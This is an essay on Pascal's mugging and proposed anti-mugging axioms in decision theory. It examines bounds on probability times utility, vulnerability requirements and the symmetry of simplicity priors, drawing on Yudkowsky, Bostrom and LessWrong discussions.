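# Anti-mugging axioms in decision theory: what they require and whether they can be justified

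## Pascal's mugging and what an axiom against it must do

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous benefit in return, or threatens an enormous harm. The agent is nearly certain that the stranger is lying. On the standard theory of rational choice, it should still pay, because the stranger can always name a figure large enough to make up for the doubt. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) presented it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*, published in the journal *Analysis*. The name echoes Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better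 bet, but the mugging needs only a large finite reward.

Most people who write about Pascal's mugging think that paying the mugger would be a mistake. An anti-mugging axiom is a constraint on an agent's probabilities, utilities or choices, adopted so that no claimed payoff, however large, can determine a decision by its size alone. Such constraints are easy to state, but it is much harder to find one that anybody would have reason to accept independently of the mugging case.

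### The theory the mugger relies on

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. If one happy day has utility 1, and two such days are twice as good, then two days have utility 2. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* works through a simple case, with money standing in for utility. A bet on a fair coin pays $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails, so its expected value is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1. Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent should bet. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay on Utilitarianism.net, describes choosing the option with the highest expected utility as the standard way to respond to risk. Part of this rule's appeal is that over a long run of such bets, the average winnings settle close to the expected value.

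The probabilities also need a source. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. If a drawer holds 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin, the prior that a randomly drawn coin is two-headed is 1 in 100. A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under another. If the drawn coin is tossed and lands heads, the ratio is 2, because heads is twice as probable with the two-headed coin as with a fair one. The posterior is the probability after the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 2 gives posterior odds of 2 to 99, which is a probability of about 2 percent.

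Most hypotheses have no known frequencies from which to set a prior probability, and one general proposal is to base it on simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a description of it. Half a million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while the record of a million coin tosses nearly always needs a program about a million bits long. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a probability of about 2^(−K), so a 10-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a thousand and a 20-bit hypothesis at about one in a million. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that formalizes Occam's razor, weights every computable hypothesis this way and then updates on the evidence. Yudkowsky's post starts from an oddity in this method, which counts the length of a program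 but not the time or memory it needs to run.

### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

Yudkowsky wanted a number that is short to write but absurdly large, so he chose 3^^^^3, which is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many layers, and nobody could write it out in digits even using every atom in the known universe. 3^^^^3 has one more arrow and is far larger still.

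In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the simulation in which we supposedly live) to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky grants that this hypothesis is much more complicated than its short English description suggests. Our world would have to be a simulation, the universe hosting it would have to support arbitrarily large computations, and the stranger would have to be in touch with an operator there. The simplicity prior therefore makes the threat very improbable, but still far more probable than 1 in 3^^^^3.

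Suppose the story about the magic powers takes c bits to describe, and the number of victims, N, takes K(N) more. The prior of the threat is then about 2^(−c−K(N)), and the expected loss from refusing is about N times that. For a typical N the product does not grow, because a typical number of n binary digits takes about n bits to specify, so each doubling of the number roughly halves the probability. But 3^^^^3 has a very short description, so K(N) is tiny compared with the number of its digits, and an extra arrow adds very little to the description. If the whole threat takes a million bits, its prior is about 1 in 10^301,030. A tower of only four threes already has more than three trillion digits, and dividing it by 10^301,030 removes only about 301,000 of them. The tower for 3^^^3 is more than seven trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Peter de Blanc gave a formal proof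 along these lines in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), constructing a sequence of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities can shrink.

One commenter under the 2007 post objected that anyone who can talk about 3^^^^3 can also talk about a probability of 1 in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky answered that an agent has to calculate its probabilities, and that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't give a probability anywhere near that small. If people could choose probabilities arbitrarily, they might as well set the probability that they are God to one. This exchange seems to me to show the central difficulty for every axiom that works through probability.

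A small enough number would save the agent's five dollars, and what is missing is a reason to believe that number.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger on such grounds, but he offered no solution. His practical worry was that an AI built on some approximation of Solomonoff induction would act on whatever the calculation yielded, even where a person would dismiss the threat.

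### A wallet against 1,000 quadrillion happy days

In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay double its contents the next day, then ten times the contents. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. But Pascal's probability falls as the promise grows. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the man is far less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

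The mugger responds to that answer by claiming that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can deliver any finite amount of utility. He asks how probable it is that he has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16). The 10 livres are worth one happy day, or 1 util, to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair trade, giving him one expected day in return. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18. Multiplying by 10^(−16) gives 100 expected days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

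Bostrom rules out several other reasons for Pascal to refuse. His Pascal has an unbounded utility function, counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, rejects risk aversion and gives later days the same weight as earlier ones. Pascal also gets little reassurance from the idea that maximizing expected utility does well over many trials. In a 2010 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a commenter imagined someone with all the money in the world paying ten dollars a time for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, and calculated that this person would still be about 94 percent likely to run out of money before the first success.

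The two muggings look alike but succeed for different reasons. Bostrom's mugger wins because Pascal commits himself to a probability before he hears the offer. If Pascal had waited and then put the chance of getting 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days below 1 in 10^18, a hundredth of the figure he gave, he would have kept his wallet. Waiting helps much less against Yudkowsky's mugger, because 3^^^3 is so much larger than 10^18. The agent can hear the full threat first, use the simplicity prior to lower the probability accordingly, and still find that the probability multiplied by 3^^^3 is astronomical.

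### Why nobody has to make the offer

The problem can arise without a mugger, so objections to the mugger do not solve it, even fair ones such as that a being with such powers should not need five dollars, or that a habit of paying would attract swindlers. A commenter under the 2007 post observed that you can "pascal-mug yourself" simply by wondering whether some act of yours decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people. In the 2010 thread, another commenter asked why anyone should wait for the mugger's offer, when the next stranger might confer the same blessing unasked in return for all your money, or the next rock might be an alien with demands of its own. On this view, if you are vulnerable to the mugger, you have already "been mugged by your own decision theory".

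Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and have the mugger make the same point to the reader, that anyone can imagine the next person they talk to is secretly him. This is one reason they think the mugging is a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with infinite expected value, since that game requires someone to produce a coin.

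A simplicity prior gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, including hypotheses on which crossing the road or typing a certain string of letters has consequences for 3^^^^3 people. Unless these consequences cancel exactly, which Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect, tiny differences among the hypotheses' probabilities decide every choice made by an agent with this prior. The mugger only draws attention to one of these hypotheses. The problem does not depend on magic either. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) moves the scene to a pub, where the mugger wants a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. An axiom that dealt only with suspicious strangers would therefore not solve the problem.

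### Three places for a constraint

*Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that began in 2018, traces the problem to three assumptions: every possibility consistent with the evidence has a probability above zero, there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, and the agent maximizes expected utility. Each assumption is attractive on its own, but together they produce absurd or incoherent results, so at least one has to change. Bostrom's numbers illustrate what changing each one would mean.

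A constraint on probabilities would require Pascal to consider the promise less likely than 1 in 10^18 once he has heard it. A constraint on utilities would let him keep his probability of 10^(−16) but require 1,000 quadrillion happy days to be worth less than 10^18 utils. If the ceiling were a million utils, the promise would have an expected value of at most a ten-billionth of a util, and he would keep the wallet. A constraint on the rule of choice would leave his probabilities and utilities unchanged but alter how he uses them to decide. For instance, it could require him to treat any probability below one in a trillion as zero.

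A subtler way to change the rule is to replace expected utility with stochastic dominance, as Tarsney (2018) does in *Exceeding Expectations*. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. Tarsney argues that this rule still requires agents to take many of the gambles that expected utility recommends, if they are uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of what they do. It does not require them to take gambles whose advantage rests on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs. Pascal is therefore permitted to refuse the mugger, but not required to. Decision theorists are similarly split over gambles of infinite expected value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many ban unbounded utilities as irrational, while others keep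 them and devise new ways to rank the gambles.

An axiom against mugging can restrict probabilities, restrict utilities or change the rule of choice, and each approach needs a different defence. Probabilities are meant to fit the world, so an axiom that lowers them needs some reason to think the promised outcome really is that unlikely. Utilities express what an agent cares about, and a common objection to capping them, which the forum series also records, is that rationality should not tell people what to want. A new rule of choice has to be defended against the general arguments for the old one. Some axioms limit the product of probability and utility without specifying which of the two to restrict, so the defence they need depends on how one reads them.

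### Four tests of whether an axiom is ad hoc

An axiom is ad hoc if its only support is that it avoids an unwanted verdict. Hiller and Hasan's dialogue gives an example. Their Pascal offers a formula in which the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000), so the expected gain stays below a millionth of a day however many days the mugger promises. The mugger then brings in his Boss, who says that 2^x colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the sums go to infinity again. Pascal responds by putting 2^x in the denominator. When asked what would motivate the new formula besides wanting to keep his wallet, he admits that he has no idea.

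His admission suggests testing every axiom by whether there is a reason for it that could persuade somebody who had never heard of the mugging. An independent reason is needed because the verdict on the mugger shows at most that one of the three assumptions is false, not which one, and dozens of incompatible constraints would all produce that verdict. If paying is plainly wrong, any theory that recommends it has a fault, and removing that fault does count in a constraint's favour. A participant in the 2010 thread took roughly this line about a requirement he had proposed himself. He knew of no reason for it "apart from Pascal's Mugging", but thought the vulnerability so serious that immunity might simply be a condition of mental stability.

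It also matters whether the axiom was fixed before the agent heard the offer. An agent may reasonably lower a probability on learning what somebody has promised, as Hiller and Hasan's mugger concedes. Bostrom's Pascal does this properly when he says that 20,000 livres are less likely to arrive than 100, because he would have said the same beforehand if asked. But an agent who replaces the formula itself each time the mugger finds a way past it will never lose an argument or learn anything from one.

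An axiom should also cover variants of the case. The 2010 thread opens with the claim that a policy of ignoring blackmail defeats Yudkowsky's threat, but that policy doesn't cover Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a gift. Several commenters in 2007 suggested that the badness of deaths levels off as their number rises. Others replied that the mugger could threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility, by the agent's own measure, instead of deaths. Variants with no mugger at all are harder to handle. A formula can also fail merely because its author did not foresee how many people might be making promises, as Hiller and Hasan show with their example of the mugger's colleagues from the Seventh Dimension.

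An axiom that blocks the mugging may still have unacceptable consequences elsewhere. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses that need vast amounts of computation, which would make 3^^^^3 simulated victims suitably improbable. He called this a hack that solves the problem, but asked whether it was true. A universe of real galaxies takes far more computation than a painted backdrop with tiny lights on it, so a strong enough penalty would lead an agent to refuse the mugger but also to doubt that distant galaxies exist.

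## The first anti-mugging axiom: a limit on probability times utility

The commenter who argued in 2010 that an agent vulnerable to the mugger is in trouble before any mugger arrives also proposed a remedy, which he called the Anti-Mugging Axiom in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*. Let E be an event, such as the mugger delivering the promised days, and let X be everything the agent currently knows. P(E|X) is the probability of the event given that knowledge, and U(E|X) is its utility. The axiom requires that for every X, there is some number B that the product P(E|X) × U(E|X) does not exceed for any event E. To cover threats as well as promises, B has to limit the absolute value of the product.

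The proposer deliberately ordered the quantifiers so that B can depend on X, which means the axiom sets no limit on how much probability-weighted utility an agent might one day discover. An agent who thinks that at most a billion lives depend on its choices can set B at a billion, then choose a larger B after learning that the galaxy is habitable. If the order were reversed, a single B would have to work for every state of knowledge the agent could ever reach.

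He later decided that "principle" was a better word than "axiom", because any proposed decision theory ought to satisfy the requirement as a theorem. This is a harder standard than adding an axiom, since a theorem has to follow from the way the agent arrives at its probabilities and utilities. A participant in another LessWrong thread, *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, argued that an axiom whose only appeal is that it yields bounded utilities does not justify them, and that one might as well assume them outright. Some well-known agents cannot meet this standard. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that under a prior like Solomonoff's, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

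### Single outcomes or all events

Whether the axiom keeps expected utility finite depends on what counts as an event. Suppose E ranges only over single, fully specified outcomes. The St. Petersburg game, as Tarsney sets it out, offers a ticket that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. If the payoffs are in utils, the nth outcome has probability 2^(−n) and utility 2^n. Their product is always 1, so the axiom holds with B = 1. But the ticket's expected utility is the sum of these products, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. An agent who satisfies the axiom would still give up a guaranteed 100 utils, or even a trillion, for the ticket, although it has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying more than 100.

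Now let E be any event, including a group of outcomes, and let U(E|X) be the expected utility given that E happens. The product of E's probability and U(E|X) is then E's contribution to the total expected utility. The event that the St. Petersburg ticket pays at most 2^k covers k outcomes, each of which contributes 1, so its product is k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no bound B holds for every such event, and the axiom excludes the game.

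On this reading, the axiom holds exactly when expected absolute utility is finite. Expected absolute utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the absolute value of its utility. If that sum is finite, no event's product can exceed it, because an event includes only some of the terms. If it is infinite, then the good outcomes or the bad ones contribute an infinite amount by themselves, and for any B, an event that includes enough of them has a product larger than B. Mathematicians call a utility function integrable with respect to the probabilities when this sum is finite. A commenter under *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that most, and perhaps all, of the trouble with unbounded utilities comes from non-integrable ones. Unbounded utilities seem basically acceptable to this commenter as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely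 enough.

One reason to want this, unrelated to muggers, is that an agent who maximizes expected utility must be able to compare expected utilities. If the good and the bad outcomes both contribute infinitely, the total depends on the order in which the agent adds them. If only the good ones do, a St. Petersburg ticket and a one-in-a-million chance of the same ticket both have infinite expected utility, so the agent cannot use expected utility to rank them. A participant in *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* would leave such lotteries out of the theory, because he thinks insisting that they have a value is no more reasonable than insisting that every sequence of real numbers converges.

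An agent with unbounded utility can satisfy the all-events version of the axiom only by giving a probability of exactly zero to being offered a St. Petersburg game in utils. If it gives the offer even a one-in-a-trillion probability, the axiom fails, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinity. Another participant asked for a logical argument that such games cannot exist, and was told that shortened versions of the game have values that grow without limit. That shows that the full game has no finite value, but somebody might still be able to offer it.

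### How large the bound may be

More than two years after the original comment, a reader asked what the bound should be. The reader argued that if it were equivalent to 20 happy years of life, muggers could keep taking from the agent until it could barely avoid starving, and that if it were less, the agent probably wouldn't bother to save for retirement. An agent will give up as much as it expects to gain, so the bound B is the most that a single offer can extract. Bostrom's Pascal valued his wallet at one happy day, so 20 years is about 7,300 wallets. B also limits sensible plans. A nearly certain pension worth 25 happy years has a product of nearly 25 years, which is over a 20-year bound. The axiom allows B to be any finite number, so an agent can set it high enough to accept the pension, but an agent with a B of 3^^^^3 also satisfies the axiom and can still be mugged.

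The reader also rearranged the inequality to make U(E|X) at most B / P(E|X). A certain event then has a utility of at most B, while an event with a probability of one in a billion may have a utility a billion times as large, which he found unintuitive. The oddity comes from treating the axiom as a limit on utilities. It can also be written as a limit on probabilities, with P(E|X) at most B / U(E|X), so that the better an event would be, the lower the maximum probability the agent may assign to it. This reading makes better sense of the mugging, but it requires a reason to think that good things are improbable in proportion to their goodness.

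### The mugger chooses what the agent knows

Another participant in the 2010 thread found a more damaging problem, which is that the mugger can change X by speaking. Let X(n) be the agent's knowledge after the mugger names the number n, with everything else held fixed. The axiom guarantees a bound for each X(n), but the bounds can grow without limit as n does.

The proposer thought this gave the mugger too much power, since someone who could make him believe anything would already control his whole mind. The objector replied that the mugger only has to make the proposer believe that the mugger said n. The proposer saw no reason for the bounds to grow this way, but conceded that his axiom did not prevent it.

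Such a case is easy to build, even for an agent whose expected utility is finite before the conversation starts. Suppose the mugger is about to name a positive whole number n and promise 100^n happy days. The agent thinks the mugger will name n with probability 99/100^n, and these probabilities add up to 1. Once the mugger has named n, the agent gives him a 1 in 10^n chance of delivering.

| Number named | Days promised | Chance that he names it | Chance that he then delivers | Expected days after hearing it | Share of the expected days beforehand |
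|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.000099 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | about 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 0.000099 |

The last column adds up to 11 over all values of n, so the mugger's promises are worth 11 expected days before he speaks, and the axiom holds even in its all-events version. After he names n, they are worth 10^n days, which is still finite, so the axiom still holds. But a mugger who wants a year of the agent's happiness can name 3, and one who wants everything the agent owns can name 60. The finite starting expectation is an average weighted by how likely the agent thinks each number is, and the mugger need not choose his number according to those probabilities.

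In general, learning something with prior probability q can multiply the expected absolute utility by as much as 1/q. This expectation stays finite whenever q is above zero, but the mugger can make q as small as he likes by naming an unexpected number.

Two users argued over a related case in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong thread in which one commenter refers to "my and RichardKenneway's versions of the anti-mugging axiom". In jsteinhardt's example, an event has a prior probability of 10^(−1000) and a utility of 10^750, for a negligible product of 10^(−250). Evidence then raises the probability to 10^(−500) and the product to 10^250. The other user, komponisto, was content to pay then, because a mugger who had raised a probability by a factor of 10^500 would have earned the money. But jsteinhardt replied that this factor is only 1,661 bits of evidence, which might arise without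 any work by the mugger. Then komponisto answered that, by that measure, 10^(−500) is only another 1,661 bits from even odds.

Paying the mugger seems reasonable if he gives real evidence of magic powers. In the table, though, the probability that he will name 6 and deliver also rises by a factor of about ten billion merely because he says "six".

### Stronger limits on the product

In response to the question about the size of the bound, the proposer suggested a stronger requirement, that probability times utility must tend to zero for any sequence of events whose utilities tend to infinity. He then offered a version he thought might be stronger still. It requires that for every e > 0 there is a utility u such that every event with a utility above u has a probability times utility below e.

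The two forms are equivalent for a fixed state of knowledge. If the second fails for some e, then for every whole number n there is an event whose utility is above n and whose probability times utility is at least e. Taking one such event for each n gives a sequence that violates the first form.

If the new requirement applies to all events, it is again equivalent to finite expected absolute utility, so it adds nothing to the original axiom. If it applies only to single outcomes, it excludes the St. Petersburg game, where every product is 1. But if the nth payoff is 2^n/n instead of 2^n, the products are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which tend to zero even though their sum is infinite.

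The reader who had asked about the bound then asked whether the reduction was meant to begin at a threat of 3^^^3 units of disutility or only at 3^^^^3. To show the problem, he set u at (3^^^^3)^2/e. The agent could then be certain of receiving 3^^^^3 utils, making probability times utility equal to 3^^^^3, without violating the requirement. This is possible because the requirement constrains only the limit and so places no restriction on any particular finite offer.

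The proposer also considered using one bound, B, for all events and all states of knowledge. This would stop the mugger from raising the bound by talking, but the proposer rejected it. If B were a million happy days, Pascal could never give a probability above 1 in 10^12 to an outcome worth 10^18 days, even if the mugger took him to the Seventh Dimension and introduced him to satisfied customers. The proposer wrote that a decision theory that rules out belief in something that could be true "is also flawed". If an agent could become certain of an outcome, the outcome's probability would then be 1, so its utility could not exceed B. A uniform bound therefore amounts to a bound on utility for any agent who can learn what has happened to it.

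### No family of claims may run away

The participant who raised the X(n) problem proposed his own requirement, that an agent not be vulnerable. He called an agent vulnerable if there is a family of bodies of evidence X(n), identical except for the number n, such that for every utility u, some n makes the probability times the utility greater than u.

He also wrote the condition as the product tending to infinity, which is slightly different. His example was a pebblesorter, a creature that assigns a heap utility 1 if its number of pebbles is prime and 0 otherwise. If the probability of getting any heap is always 0.5, the product keeps jumping between 0.5 and 0, and a mugger cannot raise it above 0.5 by changing n. If a heap of n pebbles is instead worth n when n is prime and 0 otherwise, the product still does not tend to infinity, because it keeps returning to 0, but a mugger who uses only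 prime numbers can make it as large as he likes. The definition with "for every utility u" covers this case.

One critic objected that the requirement would make him doubt he was conscious, because being conscious was worth a great deal to him. The reply was that the requirement applies only to claims containing a number that someone could increase, and "I am conscious" contains no such number.

The axiom does apply to the agent in the table. To comply, the agent must assign delivery a probability of at most C/100^n, for some fixed C, instead of 1 in 10^n. The promise is then never worth more than C expected days, whatever number the mugger names. The leverage penalty is one proposal for making probabilities fall this fast.

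To be believed, a mugger needs evidence that grows with n. Suppose C = 1 and he promises 10^18 days. His word alone gives odds of about 1 to 10^18, so he needs a likelihood ratio of 10^18 to reach even odds. Eighteen independent demonstrations would supply it if each were ten times as probable from a real magician as from a fraud. For 10^36 days he would need thirty-six. He cannot use the same set of demonstrations for every promise, because that set together with the changing number would form a new family, and the requirement would apply to that family too.

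The participant was fairly sure that his version, unlike a uniform bound, would let the agent believe in any amount of utility given enough evidence. This is true in principle, but the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of digits in the promised amount. No agent in a universe like ours could therefore collect enough evidence to believe a promise of 3^^^3 happy days, even if the promise were true.

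The requirement also rules out a fixed level of trust in the mugger's general powers. Suppose the agent assigns probability h to the mugger being able and willing to keep any promise, however large, as Bostrom's Pascal did with h = 10^(−16). Suppose also that hearing the number n doesn't change h. The product of probability and utility is then at least h times the promised utility, which grows without limit as n rises. To meet the requirement, the agent must lower h as n rises.

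A participant in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* defended this with a card trick. If you give a probability of 10^(−30) to the mugger's keeping any promise he makes, and he then promises an easy card trick, the probability that he will deliver is closer to 0.8. The participant concluded that the first estimate must have been an average over many possible promises, and that an astronomically large promise ought to lower the probability by enough to cancel the payoff. Another participant asked for a proof. He argued that a fairly simple program might interfere with other programs and have enormous effects, so he saw no obvious reason why the improbability of a magic power should be proportional to its usefulness. The card trick shows that the probability should depend on the promise, but it gives no reason to think that the probability should fall as fast as the payoff rises.

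The user gwern pointed out in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* that a mugger facing a steep penalty on large offers could split one into a billion smaller ones. The user jimrandomh replied that some single statement would combine all the smaller offers and would itself violate the axiom. If each small offer is worth one expected day, then K of them are worth K expected days, and the mugger can increase K. The agent can comply with the axiom only if it believes later offers less than earlier ones, so the axiom also constrains how the agent treats small promises.

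### The mugger who asks for nothing

One contributor to the 2010 thread proposed a version of the problem without the robbery. Pascal's Reformed Mugger offers you, one time only, any amount of utility you ask for, and wants nothing in return. How much do you ask for if you believe him enough that the amount times the probability of getting it is unbounded?

With the probabilities in the table, asking for 100^n days brings 10^n expected days, so asking for the next amount up always brings ten times as many. Every request is therefore a mistake, since a better one was available, and the agent can't follow a theory that requires choosing the best option. Because the agent loses nothing to the Reformed Mugger, this case helps test whether anything is wrong besides the risk of being cheated.

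The participant who proposed the family requirement believed that it solved this case too, and it nearly does. If the expected gain from asking for u utils is 1 − 1/u, the gain never exceeds 1, but no request is best. This hardly matters, since asking for a million utils comes within a millionth of the limit. If the products of probability and utility tend to zero instead, and the agent can ask only for whole numbers of utils, some request is best, because only finitely many requests can do better than any given one.

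This argument for limiting the product does not mention paying a mugger, but it is weaker than it seems. If the person making the offer is completely trustworthy and can supply any finite amount, there is still no best request. The agent's beliefs are accurate in this case, so the problem comes from the endless list of options. The family requirement would remove the problem by forbidding the agent to trust that person. Another commenter asked whether one must also consider the chance of getting −u after asking for u. If that chance equalled the chance of getting u, the two would cancel and every request would have an expected value of zero.

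### Whether immunity is reason enough

The proposer of the family requirement had no reason for it besides immunity to mugging, and concluded that a method of assigning probabilities and a utility function should count as incompatible if together they leave an agent open to mugging. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* appeals to a similar idea when it reports a general view that a system is irrational if it can be exploited in this way, as a "money pump".

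A money pump in the usual sense is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. This person can see from their own preferences that something has gone wrong. Pascal, by contrast, will almost certainly lose his wallet but has a small chance of an enormous gain, and his own probabilities and utilities make the exchange favourable. Calling the exchange exploitation already assumes that his probability is too high, that his utilities are wrong or that he should not be maximizing expected utility.

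The user wedrifid took this further in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*. He said that if paying the mugger maximized his expected utility, he would be delighted to pay, because a utility function is meant to represent what he wants. If he didn't want to pay, he must have written down the wrong function, much as somebody might think he likes carrots when he actually likes peaches. On this view, an unbending refusal would be evidence about the agent's utilities. It would give no reason to adjust probabilities or to prefer the family requirement to a simple ceiling on utility.

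The defence is strongest as a reason to suspect that something is wrong. An agent that gives its savings to the first stranger who names a large enough number is seriously defective for almost any practical purpose, and a designer could reasonably refuse to build it. But requiring immunity to mugging does not determine which part of the agent to change. In the same thread, komponisto described the options as accepting the mugging, limiting utility by improbability (which he called scope insensitivity), and limiting improbability by utility (which he called wishful thinking).

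The family requirement allows either kind of limit, so it has the strange result that what a person may believe can depend on what she values. Suppose two people have the same evidence and, for every positive integer n, give the mugger's promise to save 100^n lives a probability of 1 in 10^n. The first values every life equally, so the promise is worth 10^n expected lives to her. This grows without limit, which violates the requirement. The second values saving 100^n lives at 2n, the number of zeros in the total, so the promise is worth 2n/10^n to him. This never exceeds 0.2, so he complies. To comply with her values unchanged, the first person would have to believe the mugger less than the second does, because she cares more about the people he might save.

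## Requiring that promises and their opposites be equally probable

An agent can refuse the mugger without doubting his promise any more than before, provided it considers the opposite outcome equally probable. For Bostrom's Pascal, a 10^(−16) chance of 10^18 happy days gave paying an expected gain of 100 happy days. Suppose Pascal gives the same probability to losing 10^18 happy days if he pays, perhaps because some hidden power punishes people who give in to muggers. The expected loss cancels the expected gain, and he refuses because paying would still almost certainly lose him his wallet.

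The balance requirement turns this into a rule about priors. For any amount of utility U, before the agent hears an offer, "paying brings +U" must be as probable as "paying brings −U", and "refusing brings +U" must be as probable as "refusing brings −U". Call the first two probabilities p₊ and p₋ and the other two q₊ and q₋. Together, the four hypotheses raise the expected utility of paying relative to refusing by U × (p₊ − p₋ − q₊ + q₋), which is zero under the requirement, however large U is. It would also be zero if the probabilities were matched across the two acts instead, so that p₊ = q₊ and p₋ = q₋. A god who rewards paying would then be exactly as probable as a god who rewards refusing.

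Balance handles threats in the same way as promises, and it also covers cases without a mugger. If crossing the road is as likely to save 3^^^^3 people as to kill them, the two possibilities cancel out, and the agent can decide whether to cross based on ordinary risks such as traffic.

The rule requires a zero point from which to measure gains and losses. A participant in the LessWrong thread *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* noted, in a different context, that adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. But it does change which outcomes count as opposites. Probabilities can't be symmetrical about two different zero points, because the same values would then repeat forever along the scale and add up to more than 1. The natural zero point for U is whatever would have happened anyway.

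The rule must also be limited to claims for which the agent has no evidence either way. If it applied to every hypothesis about every act, drinking water would be as likely to harm a thirsty person as to help, and no act would be better than any other.

### Whether simplicity implies balance

In December 2010 two participants in the same thread disagreed about whether balance has independent support. The user jimrandomh described balance as one of two ways to satisfy the Anti-Mugging Axiom, the other being to make probabilities shrink at least as fast as utilities grow. But he saw no rule giving a claim and its opposite the same prior "unless you introduce it specifically for the purpose of anti-mugging defense".

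SilasBarta replied that the rule follows from algorithmic information theory (Kolmogorov complexity). He argued that anyone who reaches a conclusion like the mugger's by arbitrary reasoning, without real-world observations, can reach the opposite conclusion just as easily by inverting the part of the hypothesis that makes the outcome good or bad. The two hypotheses are equally complex, and since no evidence supports either one, their probabilities depend only on complexity and must be equal. He worried that the mugger's assertion might be slight evidence for one side. If the argument works for priors, though, the rule can be proved for any agent with a simplicity prior.

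A weaker version of the argument is correct. Let K₊ be the complexity of "paying brings +U" and K₋ the complexity of "paying brings −U". Running the shortest program for the first hypothesis and then reversing the sign produces the second. If the instruction to reverse the sign takes r bits, K₋ is at most K₊ + r. By the same reasoning, K₊ is at most K₋ + r. The complexities therefore differ by at most r bits, and the priors by at most a factor of 2^r. If r is 10, one hypothesis may still be 1,024 times as probable as the other.

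In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a similar result about whether an observer with a simplicity prior could work out what people want from what they do. An explanation of someone's behaviour combines a reward function, which represents their aims, with a planner, which turns those aims into actions and includes all their biases. Reversing both parts leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. For example, a person who wants money and pursues it sensibly acts exactly like a person who wants to be poor and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. They showed that the two explanations have comparable complexity, so the observer cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone's goals from the opposite goals.

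They use "comparable" to mean that the two complexities differ by no more than a constant, which is weaker than what SilasBarta needs. They also observe that reversing something twice restores the original. If a reversal adds three bits in one direction, it must remove three in the other, which leaves one member of the pair eight times as probable as its opposite. That factor matters a great deal here because the agent multiplies the difference in probability by the payoff, though it may not matter much to an observer asking whether simplicity can settle a question about human motives.

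Suppose the shortest program for "paying brings +U" has 100 bits and the shortest for "paying brings −U" has 101. The priors are 2^(−100) and 2^(−101), so cancellation leaves 2^(−101), or about 4 × 10^(−31). If U is 10^40, paying has an expected value of about 4 billion units of utility, and an agent that values five dollars at one unit should pay. If the lengths were swapped, it should give up almost 4 billion units to avoid paying.

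Even if the shortest programs for a promise and its opposite were equally long, the two could still differ in probability, because Solomonoff's full method adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a hypothesis. Suppose both claims have a shortest program of 100 bits, but one extra program of 200 bits also produces the promise, with no counterpart for the opposite claim. The promise's total weight is then greater by 2^(−200), or about 6 × 10^(−61). Multiplied by a payoff of 10^40, this difference is negligible, but multiplied by a payoff of 10^70, it comes to about 6 billion units.

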